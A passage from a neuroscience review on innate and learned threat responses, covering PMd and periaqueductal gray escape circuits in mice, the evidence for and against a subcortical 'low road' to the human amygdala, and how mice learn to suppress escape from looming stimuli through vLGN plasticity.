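Inhibiting the PMd cells with an engineered receptor slowed escape from the rat in 11 mice and from the grid in 12. It did not change freezing or how fast mice moved away from harmless objects. Silencing only the cells' fibres to the dPAG also slowed both kinds of escape, while silencing their fibres to the anteromedial thalamus had no effect. The PMd therefore helps determine how vigorously a mouse flees from both innate and learned threats.

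In earlier experiments in rats, damaging or silencing the PMd greatly reduced freezing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the species may differ, or that the drug used in some of those experiments spread to the VMHdm. They also scanned 48 people and found that activity linking the hypothalamus and the periaqueductal gray increased when the participants saw unpleasant images. The scans could not identify the hypothalamic nucleus involved, and the participants were not escaping a threat.

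The live rat was not a purely innate threat either. Each mouse in the inhibition experiment met the rat twice, once with the drug and once without, so the mouse could have learned something at the first meeting. This does not weaken the finding about the grid, because mice had no reason to flee the grid before the shock.

Learned information seems to join the pathway after the VMHdm. Tobias et al. (2023) found that VMHdm neurons in mice were more active near a live predator but not near a grid that the mice had learned to fear. The slower learning in Kunwar and colleagues' mice fits this if the VMHdm strengthens the response to the shock but does not store the memory of it. The anterior nucleus may be one place where learned information enters, since a tone that predicts a shock activates it, though less than the shock does. The PMd also receives strong input from the medial prefrontal cortex,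 which could carry information about learned threats.

Signals pass in the other direction too. *A subiculum-hypothalamic pathway functions in dynamic threat detection and memory updating* (2024) reports that the PMd's projection to the anterior medial thalamus influences memory more strongly than its projection to the periaqueductal gray does. The PMd can therefore help an animal learn where danger is and flee when it returns there. "Innate" and "learned" still describe how a stimulus came to be threatening, but they do not describe two separate escape systems, because the same PMd neurons that speed an animal's flight from a rat can also help it flee a danger it has learned about.

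## Do humans and other primates have a fast subcortical route for threat?

Discussions of human fear often merge two claims. One is that the human midbrain can drive defensive behaviour, as it does in mice. The other is that information about a visual threat reaches the amygdala before the cortex has analysed it, through a proposed "low road" that runs through the SC and the pulvinar (the primate counterpart of the lateral posterior thalamus). The first claim could be true without the second, since mice can flee from a looming disc even with the amygdala silenced.

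### Defence from the primate midbrain

The most direct human evidence comes from operations in which surgeons placed electrodes in or near the periaqueductal gray of awake patients, usually to relieve severe pain. In 1969 Nashold, Wilson and Slaughter reported that stimulating this part of the midbrain could cause intense fear. In a 1978 report by Amano and others, one patient described being chased by somebody and trying to get away. These patients could not run, so the reports are better evidence of feelings than of behaviour. The current may also have spread to neighbouring tissue, including the SC.

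Experiments on monkeys show that activity in the primate SC can trigger defensive behaviour. In 2013 DesJardin and others injected the deeper layers of the SC in nine freely moving macaques with a drug that blocks inhibition. All nine cowered, and seven also made escape-like movements.

Researchers have studied responses to an approaching threat with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. Mobbs and others (2007) had people steer a symbol through an on-screen maze while a virtual predator chased it. If the predator caught the symbol, the person could receive an electric shock. Activity was stronger in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex while the predator was far away, and shifted towards the periaqueductal gray as it closed in. In a 2010 experiment by the same group, people watched a video of a tarantula that they believed was next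 to their foot. Activity in the periaqueductal gray rose as the spider came closer.

These results fit the idea of predatory imminence, and together with the stimulation reports they are good evidence that the human midbrain takes part in defence. They tell us little about how the threat signal reaches the midbrain, because a symbol in a maze is frightening only if the participant knows what it stands for, and that almost certainly requires the cortex.

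### From conditioned tones to unseen faces

The idea of a fast subcortical route for threat came from studies of sounds that animals had learned to fear. In the 1980s Joseph LeDoux and his colleagues trained rats to expect a shock after a tone. Rats with a destroyed auditory cortex still learned to fear the tone, but rats with a damaged auditory thalamus did not. The researchers then traced fibres running from the auditory thalamus straight to the amygdala. LeDoux called this the low road and the longer route through the cortex the high road. The low road was enough for simple conditioning, but rats needed the cortex for more complex discriminations.

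According to *I'll take the low road*, LeDoux later suggested that visual threats take a similar shortcut through the SC and the pulvinar. Two kinds of human experiment made the idea popular. Some tested patients with blindsight, who have lost the primary visual cortex (V1) and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet respond to some of what appears there. Fearful faces in the blind area still activated the amygdala. Other experiments used backward masking, in which a face appears for a few hundredths of a second before another image replaces it. Participants reported not seeing the face, but their amygdala responded more if it was fearful.

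Results with blurred pictures also seemed to fit a fast subcortical route. A blurred face contains only low spatial frequencies, the coarse pattern of light and dark. In one imaging study, blurred fearful faces activated the amygdala more than faces reduced to fine detail did. This would be expected if the signal came through the visual system's large, fast "magnocellular" cells, which carry coarse information.

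The rat experiments used sounds that the animals had learned to fear, whereas these experiments used visual threats that people were supposed to recognise innately. *Emotion processing and the amygdala* (Pessoa and Adolphs, 2010) objects that the auditory system is a poor model for the visual system because it does much more of its processing below the cortex. The auditory thalamus can therefore send the amygdala a fairly refined signal.

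### The case against a visual low road

Speed was the main reason for proposing a shortcut, so Pessoa and Adolphs compared how soon different parts of the brain respond to an image. Most of the figures come from macaques:

| Region or event | Time after the image appears |
|---|---|
| SC, early response | 40–70 ms |
| Frontal eye fields (cortex) | 40–70 ms |
| Pulvinar | 60–80 ms |
| Inferotemporal cortex, shortest latencies | 60–85 ms |
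| Amygdala, any visual response | 100–200 ms |
| Amygdala, difference between threatening and other faces | 120–250 ms |

The inferotemporal cortex is a late stage of visual processing that recognises objects and faces, and it sends strong projections to the amygdala. Its fastest cells respond about as early as the pulvinar does. The last row matters most, because a neuron that fires early but equally for every face gives no information about threat. In people, most recordings available in 2010 showed the amygdala responding only after about 200 ms.

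The anatomy was also a problem for the proposed subcortical route. The upper SC, where the retinal input arrives, projects to the inferior pulvinar. But anatomists had found that in monkeys the pulvinar's projection to the amygdala came from a different part, the medial pulvinar, which exchanges signals with much of the cortex. The pulvinar appears to have no long internal connections that could join the two parts. Damage to the SC also had little effect on the responses of pulvinar neurons in monkeys, while damage to V1 abolished responses in the inferior pulvinar.

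Finally, a patient known as S.M., who lacks a working amygdala on either side, found fearful faces among distractors as quickly as other people do. In a second test, one of her eyes saw a flickering pattern that hid a face shown to the other eye, and the experimenters slowly made the face stronger until she noticed it. She noticed fearful faces sooner than happy ones, by about the same margin as seven matched controls. So the amygdala isn't necessary for this kind of fast detection. But the result comes from one person whose brain has had years to adapt, and the low road could still exist and do something else.

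Pessoa and Adolphs proposed that visual signals reach the amygdala by "many roads". Some connections skip stages in the fixed sequence of cortical areas often used to describe object recognition. V1 connects directly to V4, for example, and the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the thalamic relay that normally supplies V1, also sends some fibres straight to later areas. A first wave of coarse information can therefore cross the cortex quickly, with finer detail arriving in later waves. In their view, the pulvinar mostly helps cortical areas coordinate with each other and amplify signals that matter to the animal.

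Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues defended the subcortical route in a 2011 reply. The best evidence for it is blindsight, because a patient without V1 has lost the normal entrance to the cortical route. But Pessoa and Adolphs point out that in monkeys without V1, areas including V2, V3 and V4 still respond to images, because some fibres from the LGN bypass V1. Blindsight therefore shows only that V1 isn't needed. To show that the cortex isn't needed, researchers would have to study patients who have lost these other areas too.

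### Four questions and the methods that can answer them

The dispute has lasted partly because "the low road exists" can mean that a connection exists, that it is fast, that it carries signals about threats rather than faces in general, or that those signals affect what the person does. Each of these claims can be true without the next, and the available methods differ in which ones they can settle.

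| Method | Is there a connection? | Is it fast? | What does it carry? | Does behaviour need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracers in monkeys | Yes, cell by cell | No | No | No |
| Diffusion imaging | Suggestive | No | No | Correlations only |
| Functional MRI | Indirectly | No, the signal is too slow | Yes | No |
| Magnetoencephalography | Indirectly, through models | Yes, if the source is right | Yes | No |
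| Electrodes in the amygdala | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Damage or silencing | Only indirectly | Through delayed reactions | Partly | Yes |

Most of the research since 2010 falls in the first five rows.

### The missing connection

The anatomical objection depended on where the border between the medial and inferior pulvinar lies. For decades anatomists placed it at the brachium of the superior colliculus, a bundle of white matter. More specific stains later showed that parts of the inferior pulvinar extend above this bundle, so older studies could have assigned some inferior pulvinar cells to the medial pulvinar.

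In *A conserved pulvinar projection to the amygdala revealed in macaque monkeys*, Baldwin, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) repeated the tracing with these stains, injecting tracers into the amygdalae of three macaques. The tracers travel backwards along nerve fibres, so they mark the cells that project to the injected spot. Eight injections labelled cells in the pulvinar. The cleanest injection, confined to the lateral nucleus of the amygdala, labelled 178 pulvinar cells in the sections counted. Of these, 94 were in the medial pulvinar and 65 were in the posterior inferior pulvinar, a much smaller region that receives input from the upper SC. An injection centred on the neighbouring basal nucleus labelled nine cells, eight of them in the medial pulvinar and none in the posterior inferior pulvinar.

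The cell counts are only a rough guide to the strength of each projection, because the amount and type of tracer varied. But the finding removes the objection that the inferior pulvinar does not project to the amygdala in monkeys. It also makes primates look less unusual, since the projection in mice and tree shrews comes from what is probably the same part of the pulvinar.

The tracing does not establish a working chain from the eye to the amygdala, because nobody has yet shown that SC fibres contact the particular pulvinar cells that project to the amygdala. Baldwin and colleagues also point to other possible routes. Some retinal fibres end in the posterior inferior pulvinar and could bypass the SC. The limitans, a small thalamic nucleus, receives input from the upper SC and projects to the amygdala, so a route through it could bypass the pulvinar.

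When Yu and colleagues temporarily silenced the LGN in awake macaques, visual responses in the SC disappeared. The LGN has no direct connection to the SC, so the effect probably passed through the cortex. If the SC needs cortical input to respond to an image, a signal from the SC to the amygdala may still depend on the cortex. But in earlier experiments on anaesthetised monkeys, the uppermost SC kept responding after researchers cooled or removed V1. The conflict remains unresolved because sudden silencing can disturb distant regions more than long-standing damage does, and anaesthesia changes how the brain works. The conflict could also mean that blindsight patients rely on an SC that has adjusted to the loss of V1.

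In living people, researchers have to look for the connection with diffusion imaging, which traces nerve fibres by measuring the direction in which water moves along them. It cannot show which way signals travel, and it produces false connections and misses real ones. The largest study, *An afferent white matter pathway from the pulvinar to the amygdala* (McFadyen, Mattingley and Garrido, 2019), included 622 young adults. One of its two reconstruction methods drew computer-generated lines between the pulvinar and the amygdala, each standing for many real fibres. It found at least one line in nearly everyone, but on average only about five on the left and seven on the right. Almost all of the lines ended in the inferior pulvinar, the part that Baldwin and colleagues later found to project to the macaque amygdala. But up to 60% of the reconstructed route overlapped with large, known fibre bundles,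 so the software may have joined pieces of other pathways.

### How early the amygdala responds

Doctors sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, and these electrodes can time the amygdala's activity to the millisecond. *A fast pathway for fear in human amygdala* (Méndez-Bértolo et al., 2016) used such recordings and found that the amygdala began to respond to fearful faces 74 ms after they appeared, but did not respond this early to happy or neutral ones. The visual cortex responded to fear considerably later. According to Neuroscience News' *Direct Evidence of Ultra Fast Response to Fear in the Human Amygdala*, the patients' task was to say whether each face was a man's or a woman's, so they were not told to look for emotion.

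This result weakens the 2010 argument from speed, because responses to fearful faces already differ from responses to other faces at 74 ms. It does not quite rule out a cortical shortcut. Pessoa and Adolphs give just under 60 ms for the fastest responses in human V1 and about 10 ms for each further stage. A signal that went from V1 through V4 and the inferotemporal cortex to the amygdala would therefore arrive after about 90 ms, and one that skipped V1 would take perhaps 80 ms. Both times are longer than 74 ms, but the differences are smaller than the likely error in such rough estimates. A cortical signal would also need time to separate fearful faces from the rest, which makes the subcortical explanation somewhat more plausible.

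In *Rapid Processing of Invisible Fearful Faces in the Human Amygdala*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce the cortex's contribution by showing each face for 33 ms and then masking it with visual noise. Patients asked to name the emotion were right less than 30% of the time, no better than guessing among three answers. In nine patients with usable electrodes in the amygdala, the amygdala responded differently to blurred fearful faces than to neutral ones, starting at 88 ms. Electrodes in early visual areas and in two regions of the temporal lobe did not detect this early difference.

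The absence of a cortical response is weaker evidence than it looks. Only four to six patients had electrodes in each cortical region, and none of these electrodes covered the orbitofrontal cortex, which Pessoa and Adolphs consider a likely place for judging emotional value. Wang and colleagues also assume that a cortical route could not produce a fast response to an invisible face. But Pessoa and Adolphs had suggested that the first wave of cortical activity may occur without awareness, in which case both theories predict the same result. The paper also reports a change in rhythmic activity from 45 ms, but the change probably began later, because 45 ms is before the earliest known responses in human V1 and the analysis blurs activity in time.

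Inagaki and colleagues reported in 2023 that in macaques, too, the amygdala can respond to faces before the parts of the inferotemporal cortex that project to it. Other researchers have found neurons in the monkey pulvinar that respond quickly to snakes and faces, but Baldwin and colleagues point out that those recordings were not precise enough to distinguish the medial pulvinar from the inferior pulvinar.

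Studies of healthy volunteers have used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. It times brain activity precisely, but the amygdala lies deep, so researchers have to infer which signals come from it. Dumas, Dubal and colleagues (2013), in *MEG Evidence for Dynamic Amygdala Modulations by Gaze and Facial Emotions*, found a stronger amygdala response to fearful than to neutral faces between 130 and 170 ms, which is late enough for the signal to have come through the cortex.

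Another approach is to compare mathematical models of how brain regions influence one another and see which best predicts the recordings. Garvert, Friston and colleagues (2014) used this method in *Subcortical amygdala pathways enable rapid face processing*. They found that including a direct subcortical connection to the amygdala improved the model's fit to early responses to faces but made little difference for later ones, as a fast shortcut should. However, the method can only rank the models that researchers include. If all of them omit a fast cortical route, activity along that route could be why the subcortical model fits early responses better.

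### What the signal contains

The evidence is inconsistent on whether the proposed subcortical route carries information about threat, as a "low road" for threat should. Garvert and colleagues found that the advantage of the subcortical model did not depend on the emotion of the face, so the connection may serve faces in general. Méndez-Bértolo and others found fast responses to fearful faces but none to photographs of emotionally arousing scenes. If the route responded to threats in general, it should have responded to some of those scenes.

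Faces are also an odd choice for testing an innate alarm. A fearful face shows only that another person has noticed a danger, and an animal that relied on it would still have to find out what the danger is and where. None of the human amygdala recordings described here used anything like the looming disc.

Kragel, Čeko and colleagues (2021), in *A human colliculus-pulvinar-amygdala pathway encodes negative emotion*, tested a wider range of stimuli. They searched for fine patterns of activity that rose and fell together in two brain regions, rather than averaging the signal across each region. They first identified such patterns along the supposed route in 56 people in a powerful 7-tesla scanner. Another 48 people then saw unpleasant and pleasant pictures, heard unpleasant sounds, and felt painful heat and pressure in an ordinary 3-tesla scanner. The pulvinar pattern linked to the amygdala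 grew stronger as pictures and sounds became more unpleasant. It had no clear relationship with the pleasantness of the pleasant pictures or the intensity of pain from heat or pressure, although the pressure result was borderline (P = 0.06).

The pattern seems to follow unpleasant sights and sounds, a category broader than visual threat but narrower than everything unpleasant. It is less certain that the pattern belongs to a subcortical route. Kragel and colleagues checked their method on known pathways, such as the one from the LGN to V1. In the 7-tesla scanner, it separated real pathways from deliberately mismatched ones very well, with average correlations of 0.39 for real pathways and 0.04 for mismatched ones. In the 3-tesla scanner, the averages were 0.55 and 0.49. The tests with emotional stimuli all used the weaker scanner, where even unconnected regions appeared to vary together.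 Functional MRI is also far too slow to show whether the pulvinar became active before the cortex or because of it.

McFadyen and colleagues used functional MRI and model comparison in 237 of their 622 participants, who matched faces or shapes in the scanner. The best of 102 models combined a cortical route with a one-way route from the SC through the pulvinar to the amygdala. Because the task compared faces with shapes, the result cannot show that the subcortical route is specific to fear.

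Researchers also disagree about whether fast threat responses depend on low spatial frequencies, the coarse information that remains in a blurred image. Both sets of amygdala recordings showed fast responses only to low spatial frequencies, as the magnocellular account predicts. Earlier magnetoencephalography by McFadyen's group showed no preference for them. *Investigating the hemiretinal asymmetry in emotion processing* reports that brain responses to blurred fearful faces did not differ significantly from responses to intact or finely detailed ones. *Rapid Fear Detection Relies on High Spatial Frequencies* reports that people noticed fearful faces sooner than neutral ones only when the pictures contained fine detail.

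The last result is compatible with the electrode recordings if the amygdala's early response isn't what makes people notice fearful faces, as S.M.'s normal performance also suggests. The fast response may exist but contribute little to the behaviour that researchers usually cite to explain why it evolved.

### Does behaviour depend on the route?

Silencing the route would give the clearest answer, but nobody has reported doing so in primates to test this. Baldwin and colleagues call it an enormous gap that no experiment has tested whether the inferior or medial pulvinar is essential for processing emotional signals, or whether the pulvinar or the amygdala makes detection any faster.

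Patients with a damaged pulvinar are the nearest substitute. *Connectivity between the superior colliculus and the amygdala* describes two such cases from earlier work by Ward and colleagues. One patient reacted late to threatening images on the side opposite the damage, and the other had trouble recognising fearful expressions there. Three other patients with pulvinar damage performed normally on the face task. Ward's cases involved the medial pulvinar, where damage would also disrupt the loops between pulvinar and cortex, so they fit the many-roads account equally well.

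Patients with damage to V1 offer a stricter test because they have already lost much of the cortical route for vision. *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients* reports that unseen fearful faces did not influence these patients' responses if the pulvinar was also damaged. This is the best evidence so far that the pulvinar matters for unconscious responses to fear. However, it doesn't show that the signal went on to the amygdala, and strokes rarely damage only one structure.

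Patients like these may also have a stronger low road than other people. When Tamietto and others compared a blindsight patient with ten healthy people, the white matter of the supposed route looked denser on the side with the damaged cortex. Perhaps a minor connection became more important after the injury.

In healthy people the evidence is only correlational, and the correlations are small. In *An afferent white matter pathway from the pulvinar to the amygdala*, McFadyen and colleagues found that people with denser fibres between these two regions recognised fearful faces slightly better. Fibre density accounted for under 2% of the variation, and the test had only eight fearful faces, of which the average participant identified seven. The result appeared with one method of reconstructing fibres, while the link between fibre density and activity in the route appeared only with the other.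 The journal's reviewers found this mismatch "puzzling" and worried that some of the correlations might be spurious.

A task like this is also a weak test of defence, because people had as long as they needed to name an expression, while a low road is supposed to help when there is no time to think. Koller and others came closer to testing defence by measuring eye movements. They found that people in whom the route looked more coherent were more inclined to look towards threatening scenes. No one has yet related the route to how quickly a person flinches or steps back from an approaching object.

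### An auditory route in humans

The path from the auditory thalamus to the amygdala is well established in rats, but the question is whether it is conserved in humans. In *Functional Evidence for a Dual Route to Amygdala*, Garrido, Barnes and colleagues (2012) played tones to people who were looking at emotional faces. A model with both a cortical and a subcortical route fitted their magnetoencephalography recordings better, and the subcortical route mattered most early on.

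Two studies from Barcelona added anatomical evidence in 2026. In one, *A Direct Auditory Subcortical Route to the Amygdala Associated with Fear*, Kosteletou-Kassotaki, Cinca-Tomás and colleagues used diffusion imaging on 200 people. They found a path from the inferior colliculus, the midbrain's hearing centre, through the auditory thalamus to the basolateral amygdala. The path was missing on the left in only ten people and on the right in only 22. Denser fibres along it were associated with slightly better understanding of words in noise on one measure of density, and with having felt more fearful over the past week on another. The ordinary path from the auditory thalamus to the cortex was related to hearing but not to fearfulness.

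The anatomical finding is plausible because it closely matches the anatomy of rats. The link with fear is much less secure. The questionnaire measured anxious feelings in general, and nobody in the study heard a threatening sound. Answers to questions about lasting anxious traits showed no relationship with the path.

Cinca-Tomás, Kosteletou-Kassotaki and colleagues (2026) did use threatening sounds in *An auditory “low road” for threat processing in humans*. They made recorded voices waver in loudness either 40 or 10 times a second. The faster rate gives a voice some of the roughness of a scream. For each participant, either the male or the female voice sometimes came just before a burst of loud noise, so that it became a warning.

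The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 28 people. Once the conditioning had begun, the rough voices produced a larger response about 50 to 80 ms after they started. This happened as much for the safe voice as for the warning voice, so the early response did not distinguish danger from safety and may reflect a general state of alertness. The pupils were slightly narrower for the rough warning voice, but this difference was present from the very start of the sound, before the pupils could have reacted to it, so it is hard to interpret.

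In another 31 people, those with denser fibres between the right auditory thalamus and the amygdala showed a larger amygdala response to the rough warning voice compared with the rough safe voice. The path to the auditory cortex showed no such relationship, which supports the idea that the direct path matters. But correlations between brain structure and activity in samples this small often fail to replicate. The associations were also somewhat stronger on the left in the larger of the two studies, but appeared only on the right in the smaller one. Cinca-Tomás and colleagues advise caution until studies of larger groups have repeated the result.

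### Defence and the feeling of fear

Finding a complete low road in humans or other primates would not settle whether its activity amounts to fear. LeDoux, whose rat studies started the debate, now thinks the word "fear" has caused confusion. In 2016, he and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine proposed that there are two systems. One consists largely of subcortical circuits, including the amygdala, which detect threats and produce defensive behaviour and bodily changes such as a racing heart. The other produces the conscious feeling of fear and depends mainly on the cortex. The two usually operate together, but on this account the first can work without the second.

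LeDoux and Pine base their argument partly on experiments with masked faces, in which the amygdala responds, and sometimes the body does too, while the person reports neither seeing a face nor feeling fear. They were also concerned that drug developers test anxiety treatments largely by how they change the behaviour of rodents. If behaviour and feeling have separate causes, a drug could make patients less avoidant without making them feel less afraid, which might explain some disappointing results.

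Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington rejected the proposal. They argued that a single fear system produces freezing, a faster heartbeat and the feeling of fear, and that what people say about their fear is another of its outputs, and not an especially reliable one. One output can occur without another even when both come from the same system. For example, a person may report no fear because the system's activity was too weak to reach awareness, or because they would rather not admit to it. They also worried that making verbal report the measure of fear would cut psychiatry off from most of its animal research.

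Electrical stimulation of a subcortical defence region in the midbrain made patients feel terrified, which is a difficulty for the two-system view. LeDoux and Pine can reply that the patients' intact cortex could have turned the sudden bodily alarm into a feeling. Testing this would require stimulating the midbrain while preventing the cortex from responding, and a patient in that state might be unable to report anything.

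Patients without an amygdala complicate both positions. In 2013 Feinstein and others asked S.M. and two other people with damage to both amygdalae to breathe air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which causes a feeling of suffocation. All three panicked, though S.M. had shown hardly any fear of snakes, spiders or horror films. The amygdala therefore seems to matter for fear of things a person sees or hears, but a danger signal from inside the body can cause panic without it. This fits LeDoux and Pine's view that the amygdala does not itself generate the feeling of fear, but it fits equally well with the amygdala being only one of several routes into a fear system.

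## Can experience switch off an innate defence?

Mice can learn to ignore a looming disc, but some kinds of training work much better than others. Mederos, Blakely and colleagues report in *Overwriting an instinct* (2025) that mice with a shelter often keep running to it from a high-contrast disc through many harmless presentations over several sessions. *Visual Threat Location Impacts Brain‐Wide Visual Adaptation Networks* points out that needless escapes use energy and disrupt normal behaviour.

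Lenzi, Cossell and colleagues (2022) reported a faster method in *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice*. They used male mice that had lived alone for at least two days. Such mice fled from a looming disc on about 95% of trials. The researchers used an opaque wall to confine each mouse to the end of the arena under the monitor, where it could neither see nor reach the shelter. Over 16 minutes, the mouse saw 24 looming stimuli, whose contrast rose in eight steps. The researchers then removed the wall, let the mouse explore for seven minutes and tested it with high-contrast discs. On 171 of 177 trials, the 59 trained mice neither fled nor froze.

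The gradual rise in contrast was unnecessary. Eight mice that saw only high-contrast discs behind the wall escaped on one of 24 later trials. The wall may also be unnecessary if the contrast rises gradually, since four mice that had a shelter during training never escaped afterwards. Both methods may work because the mouse sees discs without completing an escape, since faint discs rarely make it run and a wall stops it from reaching safety.

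### Fatigue or learning?

Habituation is a form of learning in which an animal responds less and less to a repeated stimulus. An animal can also stop responding without having learned anything, because its muscles are tired or its sensory neurons have temporarily adapted. Extinction originally meant the decline of a learned fear when the warning signal keeps appearing without the shock, but some researchers now also use the term for innate responses.

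Lenzi and colleagues' mice stopped escaping because they had learned something about the disc in particular, not because they were tired. Four mice tested two weeks after training, long after any tiredness would have passed, did not escape on any of 12 trials. Trained mice still ran from a burst of noise on 11 of 12 trials, about as often as untrained mice, and retreated from a live cricket as often as before, so they could still run and still treated other things in the same place as threats.

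The effect also depended on what the mouse had done shortly before training:

| Experience before training | Mice | Escapes after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 of 30 trials (3%) |
| Fled from three discs a day earlier | 6 | 4 of 18 trials (22%) |
| Fled from three discs less than 12 minutes earlier | 6 | 13 of 18 trials (72%) |

The number of discs cannot be all that mattered, because the mice with earlier tests had seen the most discs but did not escape least. Lenzi and colleagues suggest that a recent escape temporarily makes the escape pathway more excitable, which interferes with learning. The partly activated dPAG neurons that Lefler, Fudge and colleagues found after repeated threats could be one cause of this excitability. In the earlier tests, the mice both saw high-contrast discs and ran from them, so either the sight or the running could have interfered with learning.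 The running seems more likely, because high-contrast discs behind the wall did not prevent learning.

### A brake on the superior colliculus

Something in the brain must suppress escape after this training. One candidate is the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a region next to the thalamus. Fratzl, Koltchev and colleagues (2021) studied it in mice in *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*. About 85% of its neurons are inhibitory, and many of these send fibres to the medial SC.

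The researchers suppressed the inhibitory neurons with an engineered receptor and its activating drug. Six mice given the drug fled from a low-contrast disc on 81.9% of trials, compared with 37.3% for 12 mice given saline. The drug did not change escape in mice without the receptor. Using light to silence the neurons only while the disc was present also increased escape, from 22.7% to 52.1% of trials in ten mice.

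Activating the neurons had the opposite effect. Eight mice that normally fled from high-contrast discs on nearly every trial neither fled nor froze with the light on. The light also prevented escape when it came on after the disc had appeared, but it was much less effective once the mouse had turned towards the shelter. The vLGN therefore seems better at preventing an escape than at stopping one, whereas activating the dPAG's own inhibitory neurons can stop a mouse in mid-run.

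In the deeper layers of the medial SC, activating the vLGN reduced firing by about 25% in visually responsive neurons and by about 36% in neurons that responded to sights but not sounds. Such modest reductions can have a large effect if escape depends on a threshold. In the earlier leaky-integrator illustration, an input of 3 triggers escape after 0.55 seconds when the threshold is 1. Reducing that input by 25% delays escape to 1.10 seconds, and reducing it by 36% prevents escape.

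SC neurons that responded only to sound were unaffected on average. When Fratzl and colleagues activated the vLGN's fibres in the medial SC, escape from a disc of intermediate contrast fell from 70.8% to 29.6% of trials, while escape from a sound did not change significantly. This selectivity could explain why Lenzi and colleagues' trained mice still ran from noise.

Recordings suggest that the brake also responds to experience during everyday behaviour. Activity in the vLGN's fibres to the SC was highest when a mouse was in its shelter and fell with distance from it. Activity during exploration dropped after the mouse saw a high-contrast disc, then rose again after a series of low-contrast discs had made the mouse less responsive. These differences were present before the next disc appeared, so they probably reflect how much danger the mouse expected.

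### Where the learning takes place

Mederos and colleagues, from the same laboratory, then asked whether the vLGN stores what a mouse learns about a harmless disc. They trained mice as Lenzi and colleagues had done, keeping them behind a wall and showing them discs of rising contrast. They then removed the wall and showed each mouse six to ten high-contrast discs.

The researchers suspected that the higher visual areas of the cortex were involved. These areas combine information from the primary visual cortex (V1) with information about the surroundings and past experience. Silencing the areas behind and to the side of V1 did not change how often untrained mice fled. The table shows what happened when the researchers silenced these areas, or particular connections, during or after training. Each control group had six to eight mice.

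| What was silenced with light | When | Mice | Response to the disc after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher visual areas | During training | 7 | Kept fleeing |
| Higher visual areas | After training | 8 | Rarely fled |
| Their fibres in the vLGN | During training | 11 | Kept fleeing |
| Their fibres in the SC | During training | 6 | Rarely fled |
| V1 fibres in the vLGN | During training | 7 | Rarely fled |
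| Inhibitory neurons of the vLGN | After training | 9 | Fled again while the light was on |

The cortex is therefore needed for learning to ignore the disc, but not for ignoring it afterwards. Silencing the same areas with muscimol also prevented learning in mice that had access to a shelter throughout several days of training, so the wall does not explain this result.

The last row is weaker evidence that the vLGN holds the memory, because Fratzl and colleagues had found that suppressing the vLGN makes even untrained mice more ready to flee. Silencing it might therefore override a memory stored elsewhere. To address this, Mederos and colleagues targeted only the vLGN neurons that receive input from the higher visual areas. Activating these neurons suppressed escape in six untrained mice. When the researchers killed them in another 11 mice before training, those mice later fled more often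 than seven controls (P = 0.039). Killing the vLGN neurons that receive input from V1 had no such effect, even though there are more of them.

The researchers also followed individual vLGN neurons in nine mice as the animals gradually learned to stop fleeing. They measured activity in the first 300 milliseconds after the disc appeared and excluded the few trials in which a mouse had already started to run, so the signals are unlikely to reflect movement. Responses grew stronger in 29% of the disc-responsive neurons, weakened in 13% and did not change in the rest. Most neurons excited by the higher visual areas became more responsive, and their responses stayed stronger even when the researchers silenced the input from those areas. The learned change therefore seems to lie in or near the vLGN, with the cortex needed only during learning.

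### How the vLGN neurons change

The neurons that suppress escape are themselves under inhibition, probably in part from their neighbours in the vLGN. Mederos and colleagues propose that training weakens this inhibition in the following steps:

1. As a disc looms, signals from the retina and the higher visual areas excite a vLGN neuron together.
2. Receptors called mGluR5 help trigger the neuron's release of endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabis-like molecules.
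3. The endocannabinoids travel backwards across the synapse and bind to CB1 receptors on the endings of the inhibitory cells.
4. Those endings then release less of the inhibitory transmitter GABA, and the reduction lasts.
5. The next disc excites the vLGN neuron more strongly. It inhibits the SC more, and the mouse stays where it is.

Drugs that blocked mGluR5 (15 mice), endocannabinoid production (six) or CB1 receptors (seven) all impaired learning when the researchers infused them into the vLGN before training. All three groups fled more after training than 13 mice given saline. Blocking mGluR5 in the hippocampus, which lies just above the vLGN, did not affect learning. Blocking endocannabinoid production did not change how untrained mice responded to discs of different contrasts, so the drug probably did not just make mice more fearful. Activating CB1 receptors in the vLGN with a drug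 suppressed escape for a long time without training.

Recordings from brain slices support the fourth step. In vLGN neurons that receive input from the higher visual areas, spontaneous inhibitory currents were less frequent in trained mice than in untrained ones, but about the same size. This suggests that the inhibitory endings release GABA less often, not that the receiving neurons have become less sensitive to it. Other vLGN neurons showed no change.

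Evidence at every stage from behaviour to a particular kind of synapse is rare. Alexander Heimel, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told The Transmitter that few others link brain changes so directly to changes in behaviour after experience (*Subthalamic plasticity helps mice squelch innate fear responses*). Mederos and colleagues have not yet identified which cells supply the weakened inhibition, and they expect other brain regions to contribute to the learning.

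### Is the innate response erased?

A mouse that ignores the disc seems to be holding back its escape response rather than to have lost the connections that produce it. In the vLGN experiment, trained mice fled as soon as the researchers silenced the vLGN with light, and stopped fleeing once the light was off. The escape circuit must therefore still have been intact, even if silencing the vLGN makes escape easier in general.

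Freezing can also come back after habituation. Qi, Treloar and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Context Modulates Habituation of Visually Evoked Defensive Behavior*, showed mice 130 small discs sweeping overhead in about nine minutes, with gradually rising contrast. Habituated mice then froze on 8 of 31 trials, compared with 27 of 29 for controls, and the effect lasted at least a week. When the researchers changed the context, such as the wall patterns or floor texture, the mice froze about as much as mice that had never habituated. They froze less again back in the original context, so habituation had not erased the response.

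Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, found no such return. Their mice saw looming discs repeatedly on six consecutive days in an arena with no shelter. Afterwards the discs no longer made them freeze or hide. The responses stayed low three weeks later, and also in a different room with new smells, patterns and textures. The results may differ from Qi and colleagues' because the training was longer, since how much habituation depends on context can vary with the training schedule. The two groups also used different stimuli, so a direct comparison would need to test both schedules with the same disc.

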